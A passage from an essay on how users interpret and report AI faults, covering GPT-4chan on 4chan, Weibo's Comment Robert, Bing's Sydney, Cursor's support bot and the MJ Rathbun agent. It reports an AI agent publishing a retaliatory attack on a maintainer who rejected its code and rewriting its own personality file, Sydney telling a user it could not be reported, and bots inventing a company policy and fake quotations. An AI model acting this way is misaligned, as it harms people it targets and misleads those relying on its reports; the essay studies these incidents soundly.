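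Kilcher replied that he was a YouTuber and not an academic, that he had limited how long the bots ran, and that more of the same language could hardly change a place like /pol/. He also said his critics couldn't name a single instance of actual harm. Kurenkov grants that the bots posted the sort of thing users post there anyway, but argues that they reinforced it and so had at least a small effect.

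The people on the board were also badly placed to meet the demand for an instance of harm. While the bots were running, anyone they upset would have blamed another user, and most people never learned which posts were the bots'. Kilcher logged the conversations and offered the logs to researchers, who could have looked for effects on the people in them. Without such a study, the lack of reported harm is weak evidence either way. Kilcher told The Verge that if he had to criticise himself, it would mostly be for starting the project at all.

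### What a user could have reported

A user who wanted to complain while the bots were running could have written to 4chan's moderators. The most useful complaint would have included links to a few threads and said that posts under the Seychelles flag were appearing about once a minute, day and night, and that many were blank. A moderator could have checked all of that whether the user blamed a bot or a spy. JURIST's *GPT-4chan and the Rule of Law* (2025) argues that forum operators have a duty to protect authentic conversation from bots, but notes that 4chan relies on limited moderation. Kilcher later wrote that 4chan had blocked him, but did not say whether a complaint was the reason. Blocking only the Seychelles poster would have left nine bots running.

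Kilcher, who ran the bot, did not need a report because he was already reading what people wrote about it. He would have learned from a complaint mainly that the bot was convincing, as Humphrys had learned about MGonz from the student's complaints. Recognising the bot did have some effect, since Kilcher switched it off once many users had done so, but he restarted it soon afterwards. Nobody on the board could have contacted the makers of GPT-J either, because nothing in the posts identified the model. Mistaking the bot for the government therefore probably did little to delay its removal, as even users who guessed correctly had almost nowhere better to report it.

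That changed once the video revealed the operator and the model. Kilcher had also put the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Oakden-Rayner raised this publicly on the day the video came out. Hugging Face restricted access four days later and soon disabled it altogether. By then, people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and some had posted copies elsewhere. Hugging Face had the power to act on her complaint, but it could only limit what others did with the model, because Kilcher had already retired his bots.

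The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, so a /pol/ user could also have reported the bot there. Its entry instead draws on two press articles, from Vice and The Verge, and dates the incident to 3 June, when the video came out and the posting was already over. OECD's *AI Bot Trained on 4chan Floods Forum with Hate Speech* (2022), an entry in a monitor that collects incidents from the news, is dated 8 June. A user who recognised the bot on its first day could have warned either organisation earlier, but could not have said who was running it or which model it used.

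## Weibo's Comment Robert: a labelled bot that users called a bully

People on /pol/ couldn't complain to whoever ran GPT-4chan, because they didn't know who that was. Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, runs a well-known bot of its own called Comment Robert, which it launched in December 2023 to comment on users' posts, whether or not they had asked. Users soon learned that Robert was software and that Weibo ran it, so only the motive behind its replies was in question. Many still described those replies as bullying or trolling.

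### A stranger with a verified account

Global Voices' *Weibo introduces an AI ‘Comment Robot’ to boost engagement* reports that Weibo launched Robert without a formal announcement. In early December, some users wondered why a "Big V", a verified account with many followers, had taken an interest in their posts. They took Robert for an influencer until local media exposed it as a chatbot. The verification may have encouraged the mistake, since it confirms who owns an account but not whether a human is writing.

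Robert's status later became clearer. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes Robert as openly artificial, unlike the covert political bots covered in most Western research. Weibo discloses which accounts are AI bots, and researchers have used its list to collect the bots' comments.

Many of Robert's replies were friendly, but others were badly misplaced. One user wrote that a team leader was in heaven and added a candle. Robert replied that its own family and colleagues were there too. Another user hoped that everyone they loved would be safe and healthy in the Year of the Dragon, and Robert called this unlikely before wishing the user well. In *Victims of Weibo’s ‘offensive’ and ‘terrifying’ chatbot form coalition*, Revel Cheng describes Robert complimenting someone on a headphone case that was really a wig.

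If a person had written them, the first two replies would be cruel jokes and the third would probably be sarcasm. All three can also be explained as ordinary faults. Global Voices explains that the language model behind Robert predicts which words are likely to go together without understanding them, so Robert can answer news of a death as though someone had mentioned their home town. The wig was an image-recognition error.

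Robert's tone may come partly from real trolls. Chen and colleagues say that Weibo trained it on a large amount of language from the site so that it would talk like users. The columnist 毛巾 (2026) joked in a September column, *当AI学会抬杠，人类做喷子都需要门槛了* (roughly, "now that AI has learned to quarrel, humans need qualifications to be trolls"), that Weibo's users had been distilled into a "virtual contrarian". Someone who thought Robert sounded like a Weibo troll could have been right about the source of its style, even if nobody wanted it to be rude to them.

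### The Robert Victims Alliance

Users began sending screenshots of Robert's replies to a Weibo account called the Robert Victims Alliance, which published them. The Alliance had 110,000 members by an early count and more than 390,000 by a later one. These members are presumably followers, since far fewer people sent anything in. Chen and colleagues collected just over 4,100 submissions from 31 January to 31 December 2024, or about 12 a day.

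A typical submission contained the user's original post, Robert's reply and the user's reaction, although some left out one of these. Nobody planned it, but this is close to what an engineer would want from an incident report, because it shows the system's input, its output and the harm it did. The main weakness is that users chose what to send, and Chen and colleagues warn that the collection may favour extreme, funny or upsetting exchanges.

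*A Large-Scale Dataset of Interactions Between Weibo Users and Platform-Empowered LLM Agent* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) covers 557,645 interactions involving 304,400 users over 17 months. That is about 33,000 a month, compared with about 370 monthly submissions to the Alliance. The ratio, roughly 1%, can't be used as the share of Robert's replies that went wrong, because the dataset includes only posts in which users mentioned the bot on purpose, which excludes the uninvited replies that made Robert notorious, and the Alliance's total includes only the bad replies that people sent in.

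### What the replies had in common

Chen and colleagues could use 3,946 of the submissions. Three researchers read 820 posts and sorted them into six topics, then trained a program to sort the other posts. Most were about relationships, daily life and identity, or study and work. The rest were about social events, fan communities, and sex and other sensitive subjects. The program matched the researchers' labels 93% of the time, but it was trained on those labels, so it may have been less accurate on posts they hadn't labelled.

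The topics of the posts help explain why some users took Robert's mistakes personally. Someone who has just written about a break-up or a failed exam is likely to read an irrelevant joke as mockery, while the same joke under a post about a television drama might only seem odd.

Chen and colleagues also used software to score the post, the reply and the user's reaction from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Many users who had posted something unhappy sounded more positive after Robert replied. Others had posted something cheerful and ended up angry or frustrated, sometimes even when the reply sounded supportive. The improvement in mood is hard to interpret because people who send a screenshot to a comic account have often had time to find the exchange funny. Users who were only upset may have deleted the post and told nobody.

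A second program, Google's Perspective, estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic or insulting. Robert's replies got low average scores on both measures. Chen and colleagues then read a sample by hand, concentrating on low-scoring replies that had distressed users, and found what they call "covert toxicity". An early version of Robert made light of self-harm in one reply to an upset user. In other cases, Robert repeatedly praised ordinary posts so extravagantly that the users who wrote them felt mocked. A filter for abusive language would probably miss these replies, so a company that relied on one would need its users to point them out.

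In *Artificial Intelligence or Artificial Trolls?*, Sun and Fichman (2025) searched 716 interactions from the Alliance that they classed as perceived trolling for tactics that human trolls use. The most common tactic was derailing the conversation. Robert's comments usually addressed individuals rather than groups and were much more often positive than negative in tone.

Derailing a conversation is a tactic only if the person doing it knows what the conversation was about. A human troll who answers a post about grief with a joke has usually understood the post, but a program could give the same reply because it misread the post. Sun and Fichman's finding that Robert resembled a human troll is therefore what one would expect whether Robert was trying to provoke people or often misunderstood them.

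The positive tone makes misunderstanding the better explanation, although sarcastic people can sound cheerful too. Chen and colleagues found that Robert's replies mostly used gentle, playful words of comfort or encouragement, as we would expect from a bot that tried to cheer people up but misunderstood their posts. However, all 716 interactions came from a collection of complaints, so they can't show how often Robert's replies looked like trolling in general.

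### What people meant by trolling

Lecture slides from Stanford University define trolling as premeditated antisocial behaviour. Robert could hardly have trolled anyone by that definition, because it had no plan before it received a post to answer. But Weibo's users weren't applying a formal definition, and those who made the same accusation could mean very different things by it.

Some users were clearly joking. "Victims Alliance" is a comic name for people who received strange comments, and users gave Robert affectionate nicknames such as "little radish head". Others made fun of themselves by saying they had Robert's emotional intelligence.

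The word "trolling" can also be a comparison, meaning only that the replies read like a troll's. *Why is Weibo’s AI Bot Trolling Everyone Online?*, in the magazine RADII, attributes the trolling to the bot's lack of true comprehension of language. Its writer evidently used the word for a fault without believing that the bot had a motive.

A user could also have meant the accusation literally. People do sometimes attribute a mind to something they know is a machine, as the experiments with gadgets showed. Chen and colleagues write that the harm often felt worse because users perceived the bot as socially aware yet emotionally indifferent. Those users credited Robert with some understanding of people, but they saw it as indifferent, whereas a bully is normally thought to want to hurt people.

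Other users accepted that Robert was a machine but suspected the motives of Weibo, or of others with similar technology. Global Voices quotes people who thought the bot was collecting profiles of them, and one who feared that in future nobody would be able to tell whether someone picking a fight was a real person or one of many AIs that somebody had deployed on purpose.

They were right that Weibo had a commercial purpose. The company said it wanted ordinary users to post more, and Global Voices notes that Weibo's advertising income was growing more slowly than competing video platforms'. In *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?*, Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov studied posts from the period of the launch to see whether Robert helped. Posts that received a bot comment got 23% more comments and 11% more likes, according to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement*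 (2025). People who received a bot comment later posted more about the bot, but not more overall.

Weibo could have benefited from Robert's offensive replies without having planned them. Gao and colleagues found that relevant comments attracted more engagement, which gave the company a reason to prevent replies like the one about heaven. But the strange replies made Robert famous. Chen and colleagues found that submissions about social events and sensitive subjects got the most likes, reposts and comments, and they attribute this partly to the discomfort and curiosity that Robert's provocative replies caused.

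The studies can't show how many users held each of these views. Sentiment scores can roughly separate pleased users from angry ones, but they don't show whether an angry user blames a spiteful bot, a careless company or nobody in particular. Joking outrage may also get the same score as real outrage. Sun and Fichman classified Robert's replies, which are even weaker evidence of what the recipients believed. Researchers could have asked users in a survey whether they thought the bot meant to upset them and whether they thought Weibo did. Chen and colleagues suggest interviews for future research.

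### What the label changed

Most people who knew that Robert was a bot accepted that a machine wrote its comments, though not always completely. Chen and colleagues say that users often asked whether Robert was really not a human. They may have doubted it, or they may have been complimenting its writing.

Readers couldn't have relied on the writing alone to tell whether a comment came from a bot. For *Linguistic Differences between AI and Human Comments in Weibo*, Li and Zhang (2025) trained a program to tell comments by Weibo's disclosed AI bots from comments by people. It mistook 5.26% of the bots' comments for human ones when the original post had mentioned a bot, and 11.94% when the bot had commented uninvited. Requested comments were easier to recognise because they tended to follow set patterns, such as answering a question. Anyone who calls a bot by name already expects a machine to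 answer, so a label is most useful on uninvited comments, which are also harder to tell from human ones.

People talked about Robert as though it had motives even though it was labelled as a bot. This seems to have interfered with reporting less than one might expect. A /pol/ user who suspected a government spy went looking for the spy, but a Weibo user who called Robert a bully still named the right account and attached a screenshot of its exact words, which an engineer could have used.

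It's harder to know whether the label made people more likely to report faults, because there was no comparable unlabelled bot and other things about Robert may have encouraged reports. It posted under one name, so users could connect thousands of its replies, as the Seychelles flag had let users connect the posts on /pol/. It was also famous, and people enjoyed sharing its mistakes.

The label may have been part of the fun. In an experiment with 348 active Weibo users, Gao and colleagues found that a bot's comments increased engagement partly because people knew a bot had written them. If a stranger had written the reply about heaven, most people would probably have thought it tasteless and moved on, but from a bot it was a curiosity worth showing to others. That would help explain why so many people saved the replies, though it is a guess, since the experiment measured interest in posts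 rather than willingness to report mistakes.

### What Weibo did about it

Weibo responded to complaints on 24 January 2024 by publishing a Q&A in which it apologised for offending users and causing confusion. It admitted that Robert might produce offensive comments and said that feedback would help to improve it. It also changed its policy so that Robert would interact only with people who followed its account.

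According to Global Voices, some users said that Robert could still comment on their public posts after they had blocked it, and that blocking only stopped the notifications. If so, blocking made oversight worse, because the post's author, who had the best reason to report a hurtful reply, might not know it was there, while other people could still read it.

On 13 March Weibo let Robert hold conversations instead of leaving single comments. Users could now tell it that a reply was hurtful, but complaining to a bot isn't the same as reporting a fault to the people who maintain it. The change mainly expanded what Robert could do, and it doesn't seem to have put people off. Robert's following grew from 716,000 that month to more than 1.7 million by June 2025.

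The submissions that Chen and colleagues studied can't have caused the January apology, because the earliest came a week after it. Other complaints must have reached Weibo first, perhaps directly or through the press. The bad replies continued after the apology. The one about the Year of the Dragon apparently came later, since that year began on 10 February.

Weibo appears to have improved the model later in 2024. Chen and colleagues attribute the reply about self-harm to an earlier version, and they cite an October 2024 interview with Weibo's AI team, with a title about why Robert had become smarter. In 2025 the researchers still recommended an easy way to opt out and channels for reporting harmful replies. The Alliance published its screenshots on Weibo itself, where the company's engineers could have read them, but the studies don't establish whether they did.

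## Two sets of user complaints: Bing's chatbot in 2022 and Cursor's support assistant in 2025

Journalists traced what happened to complaints about Bing's chatbot and Cursor's support assistant, so these are easier to follow than the complaints about Robert. In 2022, a user in India recognised that Bing's chatbot was faulty and told Microsoft, apparently without effect. In 2025, customers of the American startup behind Cursor mistook its assistant's error for an unpopular company decision and got an answer within hours.

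### A post on Microsoft's support forum

On 23 November 2022, someone posting as Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's public support forum that an AI chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. Sydney, as Microsoft spelled it, was the code name for a chat feature the company had been testing in India since late 2020. ChatGPT came out a week after the post, and Microsoft launched its own chatbot in February 2023 as part of a new version of its search engine, Bing.

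*'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) recounts that the bot "became rude" after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta warned that they might report it, it replied, "You cannot report me to anyone", and added that nobody would listen. Willison (2023) quotes another reply from the thread: "I do not learn or change from your feedback."

Mollman couldn't confirm that these replies were genuine. But they closely resemble conversations that other people published three months later, so anyone who invented them in November would have had to guess how Bing would behave in February. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago* also reports that the forum's edit history showed no changes to the posts.

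Gupta knew that a machine was responsible and said so in the complaint's title. Gupta still treated the bot as something to argue with, swearing at it and threatening to expose it, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. But anthropomorphism harmed this complaint no more than it did those about Robert, because Gupta named the bot and quoted what it had written.

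Other users added their own experiences to the thread. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) quotes one who wrote that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely". The customer service representative who answered wasn't sure she understood the post and asked, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?" It was, but Microsoft hadn't publicised the Indian test, and she doesn't seem to have known about it.

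### The same behaviour in February

Microsoft opened the new Bing to people on a waiting list on 7 February 2023, and within a week they were posting screenshots of strange answers. Fortune (2023) describes one user who asked when the second *Avatar* film was showing in Blackpool. The bot replied that the film wasn't out yet, although its release date had passed. On 16 February the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose wrote that the bot had told him it loved him (*A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, 2023). The next day Microsoft limited conversations to five turns.

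The limit fitted Microsoft's explanation that very long chats could confuse the model and lead to answers "in a tone that we did not intend". According to TweakTown's *Microsoft tells us why its Bing chatbot went off the rails*, the company added that this took "a lot of prompting" and that most people wouldn't run into it. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He may be right, but a user had already run into them and written to Microsoft.

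On 19 February Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Microsoft's web services, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". The next day Ben Schmidt, who worked at the information-mapping company Nomic, drew attention to Gupta's thread. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. He probably believed his first statement, since anyone who found the forum could disprove it. If so, Microsoft had assumed there were no complaints because it had failed to collect them.

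The AI expert Gary Marcus later misread Gupta's complaint in a different way. He wrote that his first reaction to the thread was "to think it's a hoax", because he couldn't believe that Microsoft had received such a warning in November and gone ahead. He soon decided that it was real. Readers can therefore mistake a report of a machine error, as well as the error itself, for a prank.

Matsakis thinks executives can be forgiven for not reading a few forum posts, but less so for being surprised. Microsoft had already withdrawn another chatbot, Tay, in 2016 after less than a day of offensive posts on Twitter.

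Microsoft limited the conversations 86 days after Gupta's post and one day after Roose's column. Both writers knew they were dealing with Microsoft's chatbot, and both described it as disturbing, so misattribution can't explain why Gupta waited so much longer. Roose's much larger audience is a likelier explanation. Microsoft also had a prominent product to protect by February, but not in November.

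### Sam's rule

Cursor is an AI coding assistant made by the startup Anysphere. In April 2025, some programmers found that logging in on one computer ended their session on another. One of them, BrokenToasterOven on Reddit, emailed customer support, and "Sam" soon replied that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature". According to *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025), the user didn't suspect that Sam was an AI.

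Anysphere had no such rule. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) explains that Sam was an AI support bot that had made the rule up, an error developers call a *hallucination*. The user described the exchange on Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Other customers took the email as confirmation of an official policy. CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* quotes some who called the policy "asinine" and "dumb". Several said they were cancelling.

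These customers mistook a machine for a person and wrongly thought the company had chosen to restrict them. Neither mistake was careless. Harrison, in *A Lesson on the risks of AI chatbots*, points out that some companies do limit devices to sell more subscriptions, and that Cursor had recently made other unpopular decisions. It is not unusual for companies to tighten their terms, and an email from customer support is normally good evidence of what those terms are.

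Cursor replied on Reddit three hours after the complaint, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. "We have no such policy," wrote Michael Truell, one of the founders, who attributed the email to "a front-line AI support bot". He said the company was checking whether a recent change to login security had caused the logouts. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, he then told Hacker News that the company had refunded the user, that it would label emails written by AI, and that a software fault had caused the logouts. Goldman writes that Truell "finally" responded and that it seemed too late. The two accounts can both be right, because angry customers had started cancelling within those three hours.

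There were two faults, and Sam's email helped to hide the original one. Programmers who keep getting logged out normally report a bug, but once support has called the logouts "expected behavior", there seems to be no bug to report. Customers who believed the email and didn't much mind could have stuck to one computer or bought a second subscription, and Anysphere might not have learned about the bug from them.

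The email caused an outcry because people hated the rule. An invented rule that customers like could go unnoticed longer. Goldman mentions an Air Canada chatbot that told customers about a refund policy that didn't exist. Customers have no reason to complain about a generous refund policy until the airline refuses to pay.

### The two complaints compared

| | Sydney, 2022 | Cursor, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
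| What the user saw | Insults from a chatbot | Unwanted logouts and an email calling them a rule |
| What the user believed | An AI chatbot was misbehaving | The company had restricted subscriptions |
| Where the complaint went | Microsoft's support forum | An email to support, then Reddit and Hacker News |
| Who read it | Other users and a puzzled representative | Many customers and a founder |
| Time from the public post to a correction | 86 days, for a limit on long chats | About three hours, for a denial of the rule |

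The two remedies in the last row are different. Truell only had to tell people that the rule didn't exist, while Microsoft had to change how its product worked. Microsoft's limit avoided the conditions in which the model went wrong but didn't repair the model. But the representative could have forwarded Gupta's post in minutes if she had known where to send it.

Gupta's complaint was also the more accurate of the two, but it was no more successful, which suggests that attributing a fault correctly is not enough to get it repaired.

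### How a wrong accusation can help

Cursor's customers protested against what they took to be a decision by the company, and their complaints exposed two faults. This is a counterexample to the claim that misattribution keeps faults from the people who could correct them. The complaints were effective partly because the customers blamed the company that runs the software, and a company may be listening to such complaints even if it meant no harm. Someone who blames a troll for the reply about pear trees will instead complain to a moderator, who can't repair the software.

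The company could also recognise the mistake easily, because Truell knew at once that no such rule existed and the complaint quoted the email that had announced it. If the complaint had accused an employee of being rude, the company might have searched for the employee.

Customers may also have complained more because they believed the company had acted on purpose. People often put up with a bug because they expect somebody to fix it, but they may complain about a decision in the hope of reversing it. The cancellations then gave Anysphere a financial reason to respond quickly. Nobody asked the customers whether they would have complained less about a bug, so this explanation for the number of complaints is a guess.

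A larger number of complaints can make up for a worse description. If each of $n$ complaints has an independent chance $p$ of reaching someone who can act on it, the chance that at least one gets through is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose an accurate complaint has a 5% chance of getting through and a misleading one has a 1% chance. The chance that at least one gets through is then about 14% for three accurate complaints and about 87% for 200 misleading ones. The 5% and 1% figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that complaints are independent, which real ones rarely are. Several people described Sydney's behaviour in Gupta's thread, but if the same puzzled representative was the only employee reading it, the extra posts added very little to the chance of getting through.

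Another Cursor customer, Melanie Warrick, a co-founder of the startup Fight Health Insurance, told Goldman that she had reported a persistent error at about the same time and received the same "canned, likely AI-generated response" several times. She stopped using the product. She may well have been right that the replies came from a machine, but her suspicion didn't get the error fixed. This is only one anecdote, and she doesn't seem to have complained on a public forum. That might have mattered more than what she believed about the replies.

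The mistaken belief still did harm. Some customers left over a rule that never existed, and those who missed the correction may still believe it did. Truell's explanation also gave people a new reason to be angry. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, wrote that users hate "being tricked by a machine posing as a human". This accusation had a better basis than the first, because the bot signed its emails with a human name and the company hadn't told customers it was a bot. Labelling the emails addressed that complaint, but a label wouldn't have told customers that the rule was false.

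### Anger and publicity

The effect of the customers' anger is difficult to separate from the effect of an audience. Roose's column drew a quick response from Microsoft although he knew he was talking to an AI. In January 2025, Virgin Money's chatbot told off a customer for using the word "Virgin", and CX Today reports that hundreds of people on social media found it funny. A hostile reading may therefore speed up correction mainly by making people want to share the story, which amusement can do equally well.

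Journalists also choose cases that have already attracted attention, so two news stories are a poor substitute for research on how users find and report faults. A customer who decides a company is greedy and cancels without telling anyone makes the same mistake as the Cursor customers, but helps nobody. There could be many such customers for each one who starts a popular thread. *Incident 1039* in the AI Incident Database records the Cursor case, but the database can't include similar errors that nobody made public.

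Both times are measured from a public post, not from the start of the fault. Microsoft had been testing versions of Sydney for about two years before Gupta wrote, and Sam may have sent the same invented rule to other customers before one of them published it. Moderators of Cursor's Reddit forum later deleted the original post. If they had deleted it before other customers saw it, the complaint could have reached someone able to correct the mistake only through Hacker News.

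## The AI agent that attacked a software maintainer in February 2026

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code. The person responsible for the agent was harder to find than Microsoft and Anysphere had been when their software went wrong. Shambaugh suspected from the start that he was dealing with a machine. People argued afterwards about whether a person had told it to attack him.

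### A task for beginners

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Anyone can propose a change to it on GitHub, a site where people store and discuss code, and a maintainer then accepts or closes the proposal. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes a proposal from an account called crabby-rathbun, made in response to a request labelled "Good first issue". The code was clearly AI-generated. The account's profile also had a row of crustacean emoji, a hint that it ran on OpenClaw, a crab-and-lobster-themed program for operating AI agents. Shambaugh closed the proposal, writing that the task was "intended for human contributors".

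Shambaugh gave his reasons in a series of blog posts with the same title, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in any new code, to save its volunteers' time. Shambaugh had also found this speed-up himself and left it for a beginner to learn from, even though writing it up took him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to be worth having, so they wouldn't have accepted it from anyone.

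The agent replied with a link to an article of about 1,100 words on its own blog, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice. A second article, Rathbun (2026), *Two Hours of War*, listed what the agent had done. The agent had looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and found at least seven speed-ups of his that matplotlib had accepted. It had then written a "scathing" post and linked to it under the closed proposal, and the article listed both of these steps under the heading "Counterattack".

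### The motive the agent supplied

The agent mainly argued that matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up from Shambaugh and rejected a 36% one from an AI. It concluded that "this is ego and insecurity, not project protection".

People often read malice into a machine's mistakes, and here a machine produced the same kind of misreading of a person. Shambaugh had closed the proposal on purpose, so it made sense to look for his reason, and his message had given part of it. The agent's article gave a worse motive instead, much as some of Walmsley and O'Madagain's participants expected people to act on the worse of two motives.

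The agent may have accused the maintainer of bad faith without resenting him. Language models learn from what people write, and programmers whose work has been turned down write a lot of angry posts. A commenter on Hacker News called such outbursts "a time-honored tradition" in open-source software. The model may have produced the accusation because similar ones often follow a rejection in the text it learned from.

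Some people believed the accusation. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its article. This is his impression of comments about himself, but it describes a new kind of misattribution, in which readers misjudged a person's motive because they believed a program's mistaken account of it.

### An agent alone, a person directing it, or a person posing as one

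Shambaugh told the Casualty Actuarial Society that he knew the account could be an agent but wasn't sure at first. But on his blog, he writes that he had already identified the author as an AI agent when the article appeared. He therefore didn't worry that it was the work of an obsessive person who might hurt him.

Others were less sure that the agent had acted alone. The security expert Bruce Schneier linked to the story in *Malicious AI* (2026), where a reader objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its instructions. A reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested that the operator had been role-playing through the agent, felt hurt when matplotlib rejected the character, and used the agent to retaliate.

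Shambaugh asked for help analysing the account's activity, and Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract it from GitHub. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The article came eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. Shambaugh took the pattern as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. He also tried to work out the operator's time zone from the hours of activity, but the agent was mostly answering other people, so the results probably reflected when Americans were awake.

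No one stays at a keyboard for 59 hours, so the record is strong evidence that software was running the account. It is much weaker evidence of who wanted the article, because an operator can type one instruction in a few seconds and leave the agent to run. Shambaugh accepts this, and said in the interview that somebody could have steered the agent for part of the time, though not all of it.

The writing is limited as evidence in the same way. The agent's posts had the bold type, lists and short leading questions typical of a language model. They were about a thousand words each, came out one after another and contained obvious factual errors. This suggests that a model composed them, but it doesn't show whether somebody asked it to.

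In his fourth post, Shambaugh put odds on three explanations:

- *The agent acted without direction: 75%.* Either the operator had given it a combative personality, or it had gradually rewritten its own.
- *The operator ordered the article, or saw it coming and approved: 20%.*
- *There was no agent: 5%.* A person wrote the article, or had a chatbot write it, and posed as an agent.

By his estimates, there was a 95% chance that an agent published the article and a 25% chance that a person intended it. Guessing that a troll was responsible would therefore have been reasonable, though probably wrong.

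Little evidence separates the first explanation from the second. Shambaugh points out that the agent later posted an apology and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit a troll. But an operator who ordered one attack and was alarmed by the reaction might have done the same. He also sees the article staying up after the apology as a sign that no one was watching, though an operator enjoying the attention would have left it up too. Somebody launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading on Hacker News, which could suggest a financial motive, but Shambaugh thinks unconnected opportunists were more likely to be behind it. His odds are a reasonable personal judgement, and another careful reader could put the second explanation at 40%.

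### A "scientific programming God"

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the article. They called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told the agent to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes, and to blog often so that they could follow its work without receiving messages. Their own messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent told them that somebody had commented on its code, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

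The operator said they had not told the agent to attack Shambaugh and had not read the article before it appeared. The statement, as Shambaugh reproduces it, also contains the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the operator probably left out a "not", since the sentences around it are all denials.

They also published the agent's personality file, a page of plain English that OpenClaw calls a "soul" document. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, call things out and support free speech. Another instruction was "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." The file contained no instruction to attack anyone, and it included the rule "Don't be an asshole."

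The line about bullying may matter most here. It implies that people will try to intimidate the agent, so a closed proposal could easily be mistaken for intimidation. If the file is genuine, the interpretation of Shambaugh's decision as hostile came partly from whoever wrote that line.

It isn't clear whether the operator or the agent wrote "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech. OpenClaw lets an agent edit its own file, and the standard version includes an invitation to do so. The operator said they didn't know when the two lines had entered the file. According to a passage quoted on Hacker News, they assumed the file had gradually changed after they connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Shambaugh noticed that some lines read like a model's work and others, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", like a person's. He thinks the operator most likely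 wrote several lines and the agent added to them.

Outsiders could check very little of this:

| What the operator said | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| They controlled the agent's accounts | They posted the statement on the agent's own blog |
| They supervised it very little | GitHub's record shows the agent's actions, but not their messages to it |
| This was its personality file | The agent posted a nearly identical text, but the operator could have supplied both |
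| They neither ordered nor read the article | Nothing public settles it |
| It ran on several companies' models | Nothing public identifies the models |

The operator's denial is weak evidence, because most operators who had ordered the article would also deny it. If every innocent operator and nine in ten guilty ones would deny it, the denial raises the odds of innocence by a factor of only about 1.1.

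The agent's own comments are no more reliable. In one, it wrote that its operator had told it, after the dispute with matplotlib, not to waste effort arguing with maintainers. That supports the operator's account of the timing. But the same comment named the operator as "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", which was the agent itself, and Shambaugh advised against relying much on the comment.

### Nobody to write to

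For those six days, people could complain to the agent, which would answer, or to GitHub. On his blog, Shambaugh asked the owner to come forward, and asked people who ran OpenClaw agents to check whether this one was theirs. Kilcher had identified himself in a video as the creator of GPT-4chan, but MJ Rathbun's operator still hasn't publicly identified themselves. The agent's name was borrowed from Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who studied crustaceans and died in 1943. A reader made the connection by tracing the agent's profile picture to her.

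The model's developer was no easier to reach. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator switched between models from different companies. As Shambaugh relays it, this kept any one company from seeing everything the agent was doing. A company that received a complaint would first have had to find out whether its model wrote the article. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 1373*, with neither the operator nor the model identified.

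GitHub had more power over the agent than anyone except its operator. It hosted the agent's account and blog and could have taken both down. A commenter on Hacker News thought GitHub could also have identified the operator, if it wanted to or a court ordered it to. Removing the account would not have switched off the agent, though, and the operator could have opened another. Shambaugh asked GitHub to leave the account in place as a public record, and asked the operator to shut the agent down. The agent then stopped posting on GitHub. Until then, it had kept submitting code to other projects and writing about its experiences.

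The operator knew about the trouble early on, so doubt about who was behind the article does not explain those six days. By the operator's own account, the agent reported that its article had drawn negative feedback, and they told it, "you should act more professional." This was in effect an incident report to the one person who could stop the agent at once, but the operator left it running and never explained why. Shambaugh suspects they were too interested in the experiment to end it.

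Doubt about whether the operator ordered the attack made it harder to say what they had done wrong. Someone who orders an attack is responsible for it, while someone who tells an agent not to ask before it replies, and then doesn't read the replies, is responsible for neglect. The operator stayed anonymous and kept any logs private, so they could claim the lesser fault without having to prove it. Their apology was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

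Shambaugh argues that whether somebody ordered the article matters less than people think. If somebody did, then anyone can now harass strangers cheaply and without being traced, and if nobody did, then an agent may attack people who get in its way. One of his readers replied that it matters a great deal, because operators can pass off deliberate abuse as a machine's error. Both have a point, since someone in Shambaugh's position needs protection in either case, but changing the personality file would help only if the operator hadn't wanted the article.

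### Invented quotations in the news

A second machine error soon followed. The technology site Ars Technica reported on the agent's article and included quotations from Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. His blog blocks AI programs, and he guessed that someone at Ars had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it had made some up because it couldn't open the page.

One reader, looking for a more innocent explanation, wondered whether Shambaugh had edited his post after Ars quoted it, but he hadn't. Within days, Ars withdrew the article and admitted that the quotations came from AI, and its senior AI reporter apologised and accepted responsibility. The AI Incident Database lists the episode as *Incident 1392*.

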